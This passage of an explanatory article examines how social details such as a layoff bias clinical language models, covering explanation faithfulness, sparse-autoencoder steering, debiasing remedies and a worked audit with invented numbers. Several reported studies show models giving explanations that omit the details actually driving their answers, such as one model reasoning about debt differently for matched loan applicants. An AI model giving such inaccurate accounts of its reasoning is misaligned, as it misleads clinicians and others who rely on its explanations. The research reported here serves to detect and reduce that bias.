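Every explanation cited the detail that barely mattered and omitted the one that did matter. The correlation between the two columns is −0.5. The published score is −0.34, with an uncertainty range of −0.92 to 0.28. It differs from the correlation because the statistical method also uses data from the other questions.

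GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned the men's wealth, but often picked the man who asked for help when wealth was left out. This suggests that mentioning wealth made the model more cautious, probably because of its safety training, rather than revealing a hidden prejudice against poor people. In its explanations, the model gave the question's ambiguity as the reason for its caution. Similarly, the word "unemployed" in a clinical note might make a model less likely to label a patient a heavy drinker, even when the rest of the note supports the label.

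Matton and colleagues also tested 30 medical exam questions, with 50 answers to each. The average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. The description of her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it, while all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

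The result for demographic details was better, since they had little effect on either GPT model's medical answers and the explanations rarely cited them. However, exam questions usually contain enough clinical facts to settle the answer, whereas a note that says only "social drinker" leaves more room for other details to matter.

### Reasons that may not have counted

An explanation can also mislead by citing a social detail that the model didn't use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and name the key facts behind each answer. They then deleted these facts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

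One case described a newborn with a heart defect whose mother had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini listed "maternal substance use" among its reasons, but deleting that history from the case did not change its answer. A doctor who read the list could have wrongly concluded that the mother's drinking affected the model's diagnosis.

The 23.3% figure is a poor estimate of how many cited facts the models used. Suppose a note records that a patient drinks a bottle of vodka a day and was previously admitted for alcohol withdrawal. If researchers delete either fact, the other still supports a "high risk" answer, so the test would count both as unused. This might be why deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), since easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer.

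Random variation in a model's answers, however, can make deleting a fact seem to matter more than it does. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, gave a different answer from its usual one in about 27% of reruns of the same question. Deleting a cited fact changed its answer 28% of the time. If both tests used the same randomness setting, the deletions may have had almost no effect on this model.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a related problem in 14 models. After 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits to a question, the model's reasoning didn't reflect the change and its answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after nearly all of these edits, so keeping it was often reasonable, but ignoring the new evidence in the reasoning is harder to defend. Corrupting the written reasoning also barely changed accuracy, which suggests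 that the answers didn't depend much on it.

### Influences that models leave out

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations acknowledge an outside influence. The researchers added hints to medical questions, and accuracy fell sharply when the hints pointed to a wrong answer. The explanations from two of the three commercial models almost never acknowledged the hint, though the researchers used a text search to find acknowledgements and may have missed some. Acknowledging the hint didn't make a model less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

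The most relevant study of personal details comes from outside medicine. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested details that might affect the decisions, and the researchers tested each one by varying it across versions of the same application. They counted a detail as an unmentioned bias if it shifted a model's decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

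Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In two applications with identical finances, it reasoned that the debt was too high in one and acceptable in the other.

Most of these effects were only a few percentage points, and the models cited many other details that influenced them, so their explanations are still worth reading. If a model cites the layoff as a reason for a high alcohol-risk rating, the hospital has something specific to investigate. The hospital should still test the model by editing the job line when the explanation omits the layoff, because the omission is only weak evidence that the layoff had no effect.

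### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for hidden influences in a model's internal activity. A language model represents each word in a note as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. A single number usually has no clear meaning because it helps represent many unrelated ideas.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that converts these activations into a much longer list of features. Training pushes almost all the features to zero for any given word, so only a few are active at once. This makes it more likely that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a disease or a legal problem. In symbols:

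z = f(h) and h ≈ Wz + b

Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and f is the part of the autoencoder that finds the features. W and b convert the features back into activations.

Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then amplify the feature or set it to zero, convert the features back into activations, and continue running the model. If a model had a feature for job loss, a researcher could set it to zero while the model read the invented note and see whether the alcohol-risk rating changed. Nobody seems to have published such a test for employment, but Ahsan and Wallace (2025) did one for race in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*

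They first found that existing feature labels could be wrong in a medical setting. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" based on ordinary text, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. They therefore relabelled the features using discharge summaries.

### Amplifying a feature for Black identity

Ahsan and Wallace studied two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran discharge summaries from Black and White patients in MIMIC-III through each model and looked for the features that best predicted race. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, so the prediction had to rely largely on other clues.

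In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American". In the smaller model, it also responded to preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, both features also responded to cocaine use and incarceration, and the smaller model's feature responded to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

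To test whether the feature could affect decisions, the researchers amplified it while each model read 500 summaries of hospital stays and answered whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. None of the reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model first answered "no" because it found nothing in the note suggesting a risk. With the feature amplified, it answered "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

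These explanations were unfaithful, because the amplified feature had changed the answers. But the experiment doesn't show that a Black patient's chance of being rated belligerent is 51 points higher than a White patient's. The researchers altered the model's activations directly, which never happens in a hospital. They also chose an amplification strength that produced many "yes" answers without too much loss of fluency, so the size of the effect partly reflects that choice.

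The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations, so amplifying it could have strengthened the idea of violence as well as Black identity. The researchers also amplified features for White identity, which changed the share of "yes" answers by −1 and +9 points. This comparison is loose because those features came from later layers than the features for Black identity. In the middle layers, the researchers could find only features that responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell". Amplifying a feature for violence that had no link to race would have been a better check.

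The prompt limits what the experiment shows about explanations. It required the model to begin with "Race:" and the patient's race, then answer "yes" or "no", and only then give its reasoning. A reader would have seen the race at the top of the reply, even though race was missing from the reasoning. The reasoning came after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced the decision. A model that reasons first might mention race more often.

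### A smaller effect in more realistic notes

Ahsan and Wallace also ran a more realistic test on the smaller Gemma model. They took 437 notes about men that contained the word "cocaine" but not the phrase "cocaine abuse". They made two versions of each, one describing the patient as African American and the other as White, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse.

The measure was the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". It was 0.15 higher on average for the Black versions, a statistically significant difference that makes the odds of "yes" about 16% higher (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16). If the model gave a White man a 50% chance of "yes", it would give an otherwise identical Black man about 54%. This difference is far smaller than the 51 points in the amplification test.

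Switching off seven race-related features changed the model's yes–no score by only 0.8%, and the racial difference remained. Amplifying a feature shows that it can influence an answer, while switching it off tests whether the answer normally depends on it. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, the model may spread information about race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts.

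Switching off the feature worked better on a simpler task. When the smaller model had to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, it made the patient Black 88% of the time. With the main race feature switched off, the share fell to 46%.

The researchers also added an instruction not to make assumptions based on race. This reduced the racial difference in four of their five clinical tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. Mentioning a sensitive topic in a prompt can have other side effects. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that a one-sentence instruction about equity led all 47 models tested to add details the case had not stated, such as a race or social situation.

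Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for other medical concepts. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found features for groups of diagnoses in all eleven open models they examined. Amplifying directions built from these features helped Qwen models make 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. But the 17 groups were as broad as "circulatory diseases", and the standard coding system puts alcohol dependence in the same group as depression and schizophrenia. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model has a separate feature for heavy drinking, or whether a layoff would activate it.

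### Where do ClinicalBERT's associations come from?

Encoders such as ClinicalBERT produce no written explanation, so researchers study their associations by giving them sentences with a missing word. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known early example. It tested SciBERT, an encoder trained on scientific papers, with a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and was "sent to" an unnamed place. SciBERT filled the gap with "hospital" for a White patient and "prison" for a Black patient. It had not yet been trained on hospital notes, so those notes couldn't have caused this association.

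*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) used a similar method with 98 sentences from MIMIC-III. It tested each sentence with eight combinations of race and gender, such as "the black male patient", and measured the probability that ClinicalBERT gave to words such as "refused", "requested" and "agitated". It then compared these probabilities with how often the words appeared in notes about patients in each racial group.

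"Refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes (15.4 vs. 7.8 per 10,000 words), but ClinicalBERT gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Of 32 significant associations, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model itself, not its training data.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. If ClinicalBERT's associations were unrelated to the word frequencies, about 16 of the 32 would be expected to run against them. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The audit's term for the mismatch, "amplification", is also inaccurate, because a model that reverses a pattern in its training data hasn't amplified it.

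A bigger problem is that the word frequencies and the model's probabilities measure different things. The word frequencies come from all the notes in the sample, grouped by the race recorded in the hospital's database. ClinicalBERT was not given that field, so it could learn about race only from the text, which rarely mentions it. Suppose doctors often write "refused" in Black patients' notes, but seldom in sentences that contain the word "Black". A model that learned these patterns perfectly would give "refused" a low probability after "Black patient", and the audit would count this as a contradiction. Soetan acknowledges that the comparison ignores context.

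The word counts are also very small. The published rates are consistent with samples of about 13,000 words for Black patients, 2,400 for Hispanic patients and 2,100 for Asian patients. The audit's tables list only 17 significant associations, not 32, and 16 of them can be compared with the word frequencies. Of these, 13 go in the opposite direction to the frequencies, a higher share than the headline figure. But seven of the 13 would match the frequencies if the word had appeared once more or once less in the sample. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for "compliance", so it is unclear whether the word was more common in Black or White patients' notes.

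The version of ClinicalBERT in the audit started as BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical research articles, and was then trained on about 2 million MIMIC-III notes (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019, *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*). An association that contradicts the notes could therefore have come from the earlier training text, which the audit didn't examine.

Comparing an encoder before and after training on hospital notes would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues did this for gender and found that training SciBERT on notes from MIMIC-III changed its associations. Before the training, its predictions differed significantly between men and women for two of eight medical topics. Afterwards, they differed for seven, and had mostly shifted towards men, who were the majority of patients for most of the topics. For high blood pressure, its predictions came to favour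 men even though the condition is about equally common in both sexes.

A researcher could run the same comparison on BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, using a sentence about a patient who was "recently laid off" with a blank where the note would describe his drinking. If only ClinicalBERT favoured words for heavy drinking, the association would probably have come from the hospital notes it was trained on. That wouldn't show that an alcohol classifier built on ClinicalBERT uses the association, because fine-tuning can change what the encoder relies on. To test that, the researcher would need to edit the job line and run the finished classifier again.

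## What reduces the bias, and what does each remedy cost?

Most tested remedies reduce bias without eliminating it, and some also remove information the model needs. A hospital can change the note, the model's training or the question it asks the model, and can test the model before using it. Researchers have mostly worked on training. Of the 267 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* that tried to reduce bias, 66% changed how the model learns, 36% changed the data and 12% adjusted the outputs.

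### Removing words from the note

The simplest remedy is to delete the words that reveal who the patient is. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, did this for gender in MIMIC-III notes. They ranked words by how much their frequency rank differed between men's and women's notes, then deleted words starting from the top. "She", "husband", "wife" and "hysterectomy" ranked high. The first 268 words accounted for 10% of the total difference.

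The researchers then trained encoders to predict each patient's gender and to detect ten common diagnoses, none of which concerned alcohol. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. Deleting the 268 words cut the gender score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, while the scores for most diagnoses barely changed. The exception was the classifier for urinary tract infection, which was poor to begin with and lost all its predictive power under the heaviest deletion.

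Minot and colleagues tested a shorter list on a smaller set of notes, deleting 20 gendered words and training BERT, a general-purpose encoder, to guess gender. After one pass through the training data, BERT scored −0.06, which suggested that the deletions had worked. After ten passes it scored 0.88, because it had learned other clues. A hospital that checked its redacted notes with a briefly trained model could wrongly conclude that the clues were gone.

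Race is also hard to hide. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nurses' notes at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. Their best models could still tell Black patients from White patients, with AUROCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUROC only to 0.73. The clues included sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, and "bruising", which nurses recorded more often for White patients. When 42 physicians read some of the redacted notes, they guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, so a human reviewer would probably not notice that the notes still reveal race.

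To see whether such clues could cause harm, Adam and colleagues simulated biased treatment decisions. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that required treatment, then assigned the treatment to eligible White patients more often than to eligible Black patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and these decisions reproduced part of the gap. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points.

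Redaction may not explain much of the reduction in bias. Ahsan and Wallace found that few MIMIC-III discharge summaries state the patient's race, so deleting explicit racial terms may change little. Deleting explicit terms for employment status probably has a similar limit, because a note without the word "unemployed" may still mention a shelter, a missed prescription or Medicaid.

### Deleting the evidence of drinking

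If a hospital deleted the invented man's whole social history, it would remove "social drinker" along with the layoff. The model would then have to judge his drinking from his age, sex and stomach pain, so it would rely more on proxies.

Deleting only the sentence about work is safer and would be enough for this man. But deleting a sentence such as "lost his warehouse job after arriving drunk" would remove both a social detail and direct evidence of a drinking problem.

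A filter for judgmental words has the same problem. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, collected 77,104 MIMIC-III notes, half of them with stigmatizing language about substance use. The most common terms were "etoh abuse", in 22% of all the notes, and "alcohol abuse", in 15%. Deleting those phrases would often delete the only record of the diagnosis, which a neutral replacement would keep.

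### How well can software find judgmental wording?

Sethi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a small open model, to detect stigmatizing notes and compared it with a keyword search. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for stigmatizing notes and the F1 for all other notes.

| Test notes | Fine-tuned model | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, half stigmatizing | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| MIMIC-III, only notes with a suspect term | 0.90 | 0.34 |
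| Another health system, half stigmatizing | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Another health system, 0.7% stigmatizing | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The last row is closest to real use. Almost all of its notes are neutral, so the F1 for neutral notes must be close to 1. An average F1 of 0.76 then implies an F1 of only about 0.52 for stigmatizing notes. If the model caught as large a share of stigmatizing notes as it did in the balanced test, only about a third of the notes it flagged were actually stigmatizing.

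Models without special training did worse. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested small Llama models on 3,643 notes. With six examples in the prompt, the best model caught 94% of stigmatizing notes but wrongly flagged 53% of the others. Without examples, it caught fewer than 20% of stigmatizing notes. Larger current models may do better.

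Fine-tuned detectors can also fail at a new hospital. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* that their best detector had an F1 of 0.96 on childbirth notes from the New York health system where they trained it, but below 0.70 on discharge summaries from Boston. The same word can be clinical in one specialty and insulting in another, so a hospital would need to label some of its own notes.

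The detector can be biased too. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, tested detectors on 754 notes, about half of them on transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. One detector's false positive rates for the two groups differed by 15.8 percentage points. Using a separate cut-off for each group reduced the difference to 6.7 points, and accuracy stayed at about 83%.

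With error rates like these, a detector is better used to alert the doctor than to edit notes by itself. Sethi and colleagues suggest showing an alert while the doctor is still drafting. The doctor can then reword a phrase such as "claims to be a social drinker" or add the reason for doubt. A wrong alert wastes a few seconds, but doctors may start to ignore alerts if most are wrong.

### Training on matched notes

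Training can teach a model to ignore a detail that remains in the note. In counterfactual data augmentation, a developer writes a second version of a training note that differs in one detail and gives both versions the same label. A stricter method also penalises the model when its answers to the two versions differ:

loss = prediction error + λ × (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the predicted risks for the two versions, and λ is the penalty's weight. If the model predicts a 20% risk when the man has a job and 35% when he has been laid off, the penalty is λ × 0.0225. The penalty is zero when the two risks are equal.

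Training a model to give a note the same label with or without a layoff makes sense if the note says "drinks a bottle of vodka a day". If it says only "social drinker", the layoff may be weak evidence, and the training removes that evidence along with any bias. The training also doesn't correct wrong labels, so if doctors missed an employed man's drinking problem, both versions of his note will have the same wrong label.

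How much this training reduces bias also depends on which details differ within each pair. Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang (2026), in *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders*, give the example of a model that assigns a higher risk to "Black male, noncompliant" than to "White male, noncompliant". Training on pairs that differ in race would reduce this difference but would not change the effect of "noncompliant". Zhu and colleagues say that clinicians apply this word more often to Black patients, so the model could still overestimate these patients' risk on average.

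### Preference optimisation

Many language models write answers instead of giving a risk score, which makes two outputs harder to compare. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They started with about 1,500 medical questions. A stronger "teacher" model, Gemini, answered each question without any demographic details. The researchers then added a random race, ethnicity or gender, had the model they were training answer twice, and preferred whichever answer was closer in meaning to the teacher's. The training minimised this loss:

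L = −log σ[(β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ]

In this formula, x is the question with the demographic details, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other answer, and π is the probability the model gives to an answer. Dividing by each answer's length, |y|, keeps length from deciding the comparison. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's.

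Before training, OpenBioLLM's answers to six of ten questions about specialist referral and imaging differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups, and its answers to one differed by 35 points. Training reduced the differences in this model and the three others. Meditron, another medical model, no longer showed significant differences in pain treatment. Accuracy on 500 questions about research abstracts did not fall much. The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher, so a hospital would not have to pay for a stronger model.

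These results are encouraging, but Poulain and colleagues varied only race, ethnicity and gender, so we don't know whether the training would stop a layoff from affecting an answer. They acknowledge that the preferred answer may be no fairer than the rejected one, because it is only closer to the teacher's. Questions about research abstracts also can't show whether a model still responds to relevant details in a patient's note. The method requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their main models.

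A later study suggests that ordinary training can work against such efforts. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small general-purpose model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a second model scored highly. The scoring model tended to give the same answer a higher score when the question mentioned a White or male person. The training made answers more helpful overall but increased the differences between answers to matched questions.

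Their most successful remedy compares the two sets of answers under the same question. For a question about a woman, the gap is:

gap = average score of answers written for the woman − average score of answers written for the man, reworded to be about her

Training pushes this gap towards zero, along with the corresponding gap for the man. This training kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of bias, but none of the four remedies tested prevented that growth. With one of the other remedies, the model did well on yes-or-no tests but still added irrelevant remarks about the person's group to longer answers. A hospital that tests only yes-or-no risk flags could therefore miss bias in the summaries that the same model writes.

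Demir and colleagues did not test clinical notes. For each of about 2,500 pairs, they had to decide whether the demographic detail should affect the answer, which takes expert judgment. *C2PO* (2025) describes expensive labelling as a common obstacle to this kind of training.

### Training on the task itself

Fine-tuning on good examples of the task can reduce unwanted rating changes without any special fairness method. When Aljohani and colleagues added active substance use disorder to a child's triage note, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 26% of cases, usually to a less urgent level. The fine-tuned version changed its rating in 8%. It still responded to new information. When they added an active seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, compared with 86% for the base model.

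But the fine-tuning used about 117,000 cases with urgency ratings from nurses. If the nurses had underrated some groups of children, the model could consistently repeat those ratings and still pass an edit test. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, fine-tuning also left a strong link between smoking and false reports of drug use, so its results depend on what the training notes contain.

### Asking the model for quotes

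Changing the task requires no training, and it can keep the job line out of the decision about alcohol. The earlier experiments suggest a design with four steps:

1. The model copies out every phrase about the patient's drinking, and software checks that each phrase appears in the note.
2. If there is no such phrase, the system returns "not recorded".
3. If the phrases give both quantity and frequency, a fixed rule compares them with the screening threshold.
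4. If the answer is still uncertain, including when nothing is recorded, a nurse asks the three AUDIT-C questions.

For the invented man, the model would copy "Social drinker" from the note and find no amount of alcohol, so a nurse would ask him how much he drinks, and his layoff would not affect the classification.

The "not recorded" answer has some direct support. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* reports that a model asked whether a patient had a history of something sometimes answered "no" when the note didn't mention it. Asking whether the history could be found in the note resolved the ambiguity. Simple questions also produced better results than questions with several steps in that study, which favours splitting up the task.

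The rest of the design, including the quoting rule and the referral to AUDIT-C, is a proposal, although AUDIT-C itself is an established screen. Quoting alone would be a weak safeguard, because the models that Sakib and colleagues tested also had to copy out the relevant words first, and false reports of drug use were still common. If a model quotes "EtOH" as evidence of drug use, the software will confirm only that the word is in the note. A second check would have to establish that the phrase refers to the right substance and the right patient.

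The main drawback is the staff time required. If a hospital's notes were as incomplete as those in the Oslo study, a nurse would have to question more than half of the patients who drink above the low-risk level. This design therefore saves less work than a model that always gives an answer. AUDIT-C will also miss some patients who understate their drinking.

### What the 2026 framework asks for

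Zhu and colleagues propose a framework for text models that deal with substance use, based on finding and reducing bias, considering fairness throughout the design, and involving the people affected. They want developers to report errors by race, income and location, although data on race in health records are often missing or unreliable. They also recommend consulting people who use drugs, who can explain terms that a keyword search might miss, such as "tranq", a street name for the sedative xylazine.

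Zhu and colleagues present their framework in an opinion piece with no new test results. Citing the opioid classifier, they suggest that group-specific cut-offs can equalise error rates without losing overall accuracy. Recalibration worked for that classifier but did little for the alcohol classifier, so a hospital can't assume it will help. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fairness goals conflict and leave each setting to choose between them, so a hospital that adopts the framework still has to decide how large a difference between groups it will accept.

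### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital wants a model to flag unhealthy alcohol use from admission notes and enter the result in the chart. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any test results, the hospital fixes the model's cut-off and sets these limits:

- A layoff may change the share of patients flagged by at most 2 percentage points, and the whole 95% confidence interval must be within that limit.
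- A clear statement of heavy drinking must produce a flag in at least 95% of notes.
- Sensitivity must be at least 75% for both employed and unemployed patients, and their false positive rates must be within 3 points of each other.

The hospital takes 1,000 notes on employed patients. Half use the phrase "social drinker" and half give the amount the patient drinks. The hospital runs the model twice on each original note and once on each of three edited versions. The model flags 200 of the original notes.

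| Second run | Flags added | Flags removed | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same note again | 26 | 24 | +0.2 points | −1.2 to 1.6 |
| "Warehouse" becomes "depot" | 27 | 25 | +0.2 points | −1.2 to 1.6 |
| "Works" becomes "recently laid off" | 71 | 21 | +5.0 points | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| Alcohol line becomes "a bottle of vodka a day" | 787 | 2 | +78.5 points | 75.9 to 81.1 |

If u is the number of flags added, d the number removed and n the number of notes, the calculation is:

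net change = (u − d) / n

standard error = √[u + d − (u − d)²/n] / n

The interval is the net change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The model passes the vodka test, flagging 985 of 1,000 notes, but fails the layoff test. The reruns and the neutral edit show that random variation can't explain the failure.

Counting added and removed flags separately is important because a combined count can hide opposite effects. In the audit by Aljohani and colleagues, mentioning stable housing changed the base model's rating in 19% of cases, mostly to a less urgent one, while mentioning homelessness changed it in 18%, mostly to a more urgent one. They also ran each model five times on the same cases and excluded one that gave the same answer all five times in only 4% of cases.

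Edits don't show whether the flags are correct, and as Purkayastha and colleagues argue, accuracy and stability are separate properties. So the hospital also gives AUDIT to 3,000 patients, whatever the model says about them:

| | Unemployed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| With unhealthy alcohol use | 150 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged | 126 (84%) | 105 (70%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 81 of 1,350 (6%) | 27 of 1,350 (2%) |

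The model's overall sensitivity of 77% would pass on its own, but the model fails because it misses too many employed patients and wrongly flags too many unemployed ones. This screening is the expensive part of the audit, and it would require far more patients at a hospital where unhealthy drinking is less common.

The hospital then looks at where the layoff added flags. In the "social drinker" notes, the net increase was 45 out of 500, or 9 points. In the notes that gave an amount, it was 5 out of 500, or 1 point. Screening the patients with vague notes using AUDIT-C instead would therefore remove most of the increase. But with only 500 notes, the interval around that 1 point runs from about −1 to 3, and its upper end exceeds the 2-point limit. If the increase stayed at 1 point, the hospital would need about 1,900 notes with stated amounts to confirm that it is within the limit. It would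 also have to recheck the error rates for the patients the model still classifies. Raising the limit to 3 points after seeing the result would take less work, but it would defeat the purpose of setting a limit in advance.

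## Has this bias been shown to affect patient care?

This bias has not been shown to affect patient care. Showing that would require evidence that a social detail changed a model's output, that the output changed a clinician's decision, and that the decision left the patient worse off. Nobody seems to have followed all three steps in the same patients. Separate studies of individual steps suggest that harm is possible, but hardly anyone has looked for it in real care.

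A model's bias can affect the care of fewer patients than it flags, because clinicians may not act on every flag. Suppose a hospital used the model from the worked audit, in which a layoff added 5 flags per 100 patients. Among 1,000 recently laid-off patients, there would be about 50 extra flags. If clinicians acted on 22% of them, as they did with an opioid alert in Wisconsin, 11 more patients would see an addiction specialist. Some of the 11 would have a drinking problem and might benefit. The others would have an awkward conversation and perhaps an entry in their records that later doctors believe.

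### The opioid alert in Wisconsin

The best evidence from real care concerns opioids. In *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, Frimpong and Hlormenu (2026) searched for studies published up to July 2026 and found a deployed AI screening tool only for opioids. The tool is the opioid part of SMART-AI, which the University of Wisconsin's hospital introduced across its adult wards in March 2023. According to *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, the hospital already screened patients for alcohol misuse with AUDIT-C, so opioids were the bigger gap in screening.

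In the alert system described in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024), the software recalculated a patient's estimated probability of opioid misuse whenever staff added a note. If the probability was above 5%, an alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart. The alert recommended a consultation with the hospital's addiction specialists and preselected a scale for measuring opioid withdrawal. One man who came in with abdominal pain, and whose medical history included a heroin overdose, scored 68%.

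The researchers compared hospital stays from March to October 2023 with those from the same months in 2021 and 2022, 51,760 stays in total. The odds ratios below are adjusted for age, sex, race, insurance and other illnesses.

| Outcome | Before | With the alert | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93–1.28) |
| Medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69–1.09) |
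| Readmission within 30 days, patients who had a consultation | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30–0.91) |
| Readmission within 30 days, all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94–1.07) |

The study met its main aim, which was to show that consultations would be no less common with the alert than without it. But this aim was easy to meet, because doctors could still refer patients on their own initiative while the alert was running.

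The readmission result has attracted more attention. The study compared everyone who had a consultation in 2023 with everyone who had one in the earlier periods, and only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came directly through the alert. *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, incorrectly describes the result as 47% lower odds of readmission for patients whom the AI identified than for patients whom doctors referred.

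Those 34 patients can't explain most of the improvement. At the earlier rate, about 37 of the 267 patients would have been readmitted within 30 days, but only 21 were, about 16 fewer. About 5 of the 34 would have been readmitted at the earlier rate, so even if none were, they would account for less than a third of the drop.

The alert may have helped in other ways, for example by prompting a doctor to order the consultation separately. But the mix of patients also changed, with less unhealthy alcohol use among those who had a consultation in 2023. Frimpong and Hlormenu treat the result as an association, not a proven effect.

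This also affects the cost estimate. Afshar and colleagues calculate that the hospital spent $6,801 for each readmission it avoided, assuming the alert prevented all 16. If the alert prevented only 5, the figure would be nearly $23,000, more than the $16,300 they give as the average cost of a readmission. Neither estimate per avoided readmission includes the $355,700 it cost to build and introduce the system.

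Clinicians mostly ignored the alert. It appeared 4,328 times during 157 hospital stays, a median of 10 per stay, and they dismissed about nine in ten alerts without giving a reason. In a hospital like this, ignoring alerts would reduce both the harm from biased flags and the benefit of correct ones.

### Did the alert change who got help?

The study doesn't report the alert's effect separately by race or insurance, and it has no data on employment or housing. Its tables do show who received consultations in each period.

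After the hospital introduced the alert, Black patients' share of consultations rose from 11.5% to 16.5%, while their share of inpatients stayed at 5.8%. The alert may have identified Black patients whom doctors had been missing, or it may have flagged too many. The change could also be due to chance, because the overall racial mix of patients who received consultations did not differ significantly between the two periods.

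Insurance is the closest thing in the data to a social detail. Patients on Medicaid made up 11% of inpatients but more than half of those who had a consultation. That share barely changed, from 52.4% before the alert to 55.1% with it, so there is no sign that the alert steered referrals towards poorer patients. This is weak evidence, however, because only 34 consultations came through the alert, and even a strong bias in its flags would hardly change the totals.

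The study's final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*. Its supplement gives adjusted odds for each racial group, with both periods combined. Dividing the published figures gives Black patients about 19% lower odds of a consultation than White patients with similar insurance, age and health, and about 29% lower odds of receiving medication. The supplement includes no test of whether these gaps changed after the alert began. The researchers could test this with their existing data, but the small number of Black patients would make the answer imprecise.

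### 48,000 possible drinkers in Michigan

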